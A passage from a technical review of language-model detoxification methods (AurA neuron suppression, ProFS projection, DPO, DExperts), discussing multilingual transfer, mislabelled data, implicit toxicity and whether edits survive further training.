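Some of the 36 value vectors promote related words in several languages. Neuron 5723 in layer 14 promotes words such as "sex", "porn", "seks", "sexuelle" and "sessuale". Neuron 2337 in layer 13 promotes "propaganda", "corrupt" and "fraud", along with the German "Politiker" and part of the Russian word for propaganda. Neuron 7176, also in layer 13, promotes mostly ordinary words for women and girls in German, French, Spanish, Russian, Dutch and other languages. Suppressing it could make the model less likely to mention women.

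Li and colleagues then subtracted a constant γ from the activations of all 36 neurons. Average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032, so vectors chosen with English data can reduce toxicity in many languages.

The experiment doesn't show that these 36 neurons caused four-fifths of the toxicity. Subtracting γ from a neuron's activation has the same effect as subtracting γ times its value vector, which can lower toxicity even when the neuron is inactive. The main results also include fluency scores for DPO but not for this intervention, so some of the drop could come from the text becoming less fluent.

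Li and colleagues selected the 36 neurons with English prompts, but these neurons also had positive average activations in many of the other languages. The neurons therefore seem to be multilingual in two ways, since toxic prompts in different languages activate them and they promote words in different languages.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned six multilingual models with DPO, using only the English pairs that Lee and colleagues had built. They report the chance of at least one toxic continuation among 25, averaged over the 17 languages:

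| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Perplexity of the continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 → 25.4 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 → 17.0 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 → 18.3 |

Toxicity fell sharply in every model, including the two Llama models, which had been trained on relatively little text in other languages. The effect was weaker in the four larger models, probably because Li and colleagues trained less than 2% of those models' parameters, compared with all the parameters of the two smaller ones. Perplexity rose in every model, and in most of them the continuations also became more repetitive.

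In mGPT, DPO reduced toxicity most in Romance and Germanic languages and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li and colleagues thought that this might depend on how similarly the model represents each language and English. To measure that similarity, they checked how often the model's internal vectors correctly matched 200 prompts to their English translations. Matching accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity, accounting for about half of the variation between languages. The four languages with the smallest reductions also had the least text in mGPT's training data, so the study can't separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of distance from English.

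Li and colleagues attribute DPO's transfer across languages to the suppression of the 36 shared neurons, because their activations fell in all 17 languages, but this evidence is correlational. In Yang and colleagues' patching experiment, similar neurons explained only about a quarter of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium. Repeating that experiment in mGPT for each language would show whether the shared neurons explain more of the effect there.

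The results also don't extend to every language or every kind of safety training. All 17 languages have a fair amount of text online, and Li and colleagues did not check how well DPO reduces abuse that is specific to one culture. They cite several studies in which training a model to refuse malicious requests transferred poorly between languages. The multilingual result is encouraging but indirect evidence for AurA and for ProFS, which projects toxic directions out of the weights. AurA selects neurons by their response to English comments, so some of them may be detecting English slang.

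### Wrong labels in the data

People disagree about what is toxic, so any labelled dataset contains mistakes. Uppaal and colleagues simulated these mistakes by swapping the preferred and rejected texts in some of their 500 pairs before applying DPO or ProFS to GPT-2 medium. The unmodified model has a toxicity score of 0.480.

| Pairs with swapped labels | Toxicity after DPO | Toxicity after ProFS |
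|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.376 | 0.268 |
| 10% | 0.421 | 0.265 |
| 20% | 0.446 | 0.267 |
| 30% | 0.458 | 0.268 |
| 40% | 0.480 | 0.273 |
| 50% | 0.514 | 0.282 |

The rows for 10% and 20% are probably the most relevant to real data. With 10% of the labels swapped, DPO kept only 57% of its effect, compared with the 80% it would have kept if each swapped pair cancelled out one correct pair. With 40% swapped, it had no effect.

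ProFS barely changed. As Uppaal and colleagues explain, the directions it removes are the main eigenvectors of

TᵀT = Σ_i d_i d_iᵀ

and this sum stays the same when swapped labels turn a pair's difference d_i into −d_i.

This is strictly true only if the mean vector μ also stays the same. Swapping labels changes μ slightly, because ProFS computes it from the texts labelled non-toxic. The change hardly matters in GPT-2, where the means of the toxic and non-toxic texts point in almost the same direction. The rise from 0.268 to 0.282 is no larger than the variation between runs.

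The calculation covers only swapped labels. If an annotator marks a harmless text as toxic and pairs it with another harmless text, the difference between them can point in any direction, and ProFS treats it like any other difference. Enough of these mistakes would add noise to the toxic directions. If the mistakes were systematic, for example because annotators often marked a dialect as toxic, ProFS could also remove the dialect.

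AurA has no such protection against swapped labels, because it needs to know which sentences are toxic. Suppose a share r of the sentences in each group belongs in the other group, and the errors are random. A neuron's measured AUROC is then

0.5 + (1 − 2r)(AUROC − 0.5)

where the AUROC on the right is the value with correct labels. With 10% of errors, a strong expert's AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.78, and AurA multiplies its response by 0.44 instead of 0.30. The intervention becomes weaker but still acts in the right direction. With half of the labels wrong, every neuron would look like a random classifier, and apart from chance variation AurA would do nothing.

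### Toxic text without offensive words

A sentence can be hateful without containing an offensive word. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Satishkumar, 2026) gives the example of a claim that most members of some group are poor "because they don't value education". Each word is harmless on its own, and the contempt comes from how the sentence combines them.

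A search for toxic words, such as the ten-token test or the word list in GloSS, is likely to miss neurons that contribute to toxic sentences by promoting ordinary words. Even if researchers found these neurons, suppressing them could also impair harmless text that needs the same words, such as an article about school funding.

AurA's search could in principle do better, since it scores neurons by their response to whole sentences, regardless of which words the neurons promote. But this would work only if a neuron responds to stereotypes and the example sentences contain enough of them to raise its AUROC. If most of Jigsaw's toxic comments are openly abusive, a neuron that detects only polite contempt will score close to 0.5.

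Some evidence comes from DExperts, which steers a model using two others, one of them fine-tuned on toxic comments. Surana and colleagues applied it to the small version of GPT-2 and scored one continuation per prompt with Perspective. On RealToxicityPrompts, 95.8% of the unmodified model's continuations scored below 0.5, compared with 100% for DExperts. On prompts from ToxiGen, whose hateful statements mostly contain no slurs or swear words, 98.5% of DExperts continuations scored below 0.5.

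Surana and colleagues attribute the failures to the model fine-tuned on toxic comments, which had seen mainly explicit abuse. Neurons chosen with Jigsaw data would have the same limitation. But the evidence is weak, because they did not run the unmodified GPT-2 on ToxiGen, so DExperts could have removed most of the implicit toxicity or almost none of it. They also allowed 30 tokens per continuation on ToxiGen, instead of the 20 used for the other prompts, which gave the model more chances to write something toxic. And Perspective tends to miss hatred without offensive words, so the true share of harmless continuations was probably below 98.5%.

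They also report that DExperts took longer on ToxiGen (3.2 seconds per continuation, compared with 2.0) and interpret this as extra work on difficult prompts. But DExperts does the same calculation for every token. Continuations that are 50% longer should take about 3.0 seconds, so length accounts for most of the difference.

The main studies of neuron interventions have not tested implicit toxicity. The challenge prompts mostly elicit open abuse, and HONEST relies on a list of hurtful terms. In the closest result, Wang, Chen and colleagues lowered Detoxify scores on ToxiGen sentences by shifting attention heads rather than changing MLP neurons.

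Uppaal and colleagues ran a related test on a Mistral-7B model edited with ProFS. They gave it prompts with a toxic purpose but no toxic vocabulary, and report that the model recognised the malicious intent. This version of ProFS used pairs of helpful and harmless answers rather than toxic and non-toxic text, so the test is better evidence of how the model handles harmful requests than of whether it writes stereotypes.

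A better experiment would give ToxiGen prompts to a model before and after a neuron edit and have people rate the continuations for toxicity. An automatic classifier would be a poor substitute for human raters, because it could miss the same kinds of toxic text that the edit fails to suppress.

### Training after the intervention

DPO leaves the toxic value vectors almost intact, and Lee and colleagues found that a small change to the weights was enough to make a DPO-trained model toxic again. Qi and colleagues (2023), cited by Uppaal and colleagues, found that further fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the user doesn't intend it.

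DINM is an editing method that adjusts a model's toxic parameters using a single example. Surana and colleagues describe its changes as permanent, whereas fine-tuning and DPO may only suppress the activations of those parameters. DINM's changes are permanent only in the sense that they are stored in the weights, and further training changes those same weights.

It is unclear whether the suppression from AurA or ProFS would survive further training. Suau and colleagues didn't fine-tune any model after applying AurA, and in their main experiments Uppaal and colleagues measured toxicity straight after the ProFS edit.

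The arithmetic of training gives some idea of what to expect. Let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to an MLP layer's output. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes each value vector to

v_i ← v_i − η m_i g

After ProFS has removed a direction b, the value vectors have no component along it. After one training step, v_i has the component −η m_i (b · g), so the direction returns unless b · g happens to be zero. On the same input, the layer's output along b changes by

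−η (b · g) Σ_i m_i²

Since m_i² is never negative, the neurons' contributions add up rather than cancel. For example, suppose 1,000 neurons each have an activation of 0.5 and η(b · g) is −0.001. Each value vector gains a component of only 0.0005, but together they add 0.25 to the output.

Whether this makes the model more toxic depends on the training data. Formal, polite text does not train the model to make swear words more likely. But one of the directions that ProFS removes from GPT-2 seems to represent casual speech as well as abuse. Fine-tuning on casual conversation could therefore restore part of that direction even if the data contained no abuse.

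Neurons weakened by AurA can also recover, because training can enlarge their input weights again. Even setting a neuron's key vector to zero doesn't prevent this in GPT-2. GELU has a slope of 0.5 at zero, so the key still receives a gradient as long as the value vector isn't zero. Setting the key, bias and value vector all to zero makes every gradient for that neuron zero, so it stays inactive, but other neurons could still learn to promote the same words.

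A developer could instead apply the edit again after each round of training. This is straightforward for ProFS, because projecting out a direction twice has the same effect as doing it once. Applying AurA's factors twice would weaken the neurons too much, since a factor of 0.4 would become 0.16. The developer would have to measure each neuron's AUROC again. After long training, the toxic directions may have changed, and the developer would then have to find new ones for ProFS.

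To find out how long an edit lasts, researchers could take an unmodified model, an edited one and one trained with DPO, fine-tune all three on the same harmless data, and measure their toxicity at regular intervals. The unmodified model would be an important control, because harmless training data may reduce toxicity even without an edit.
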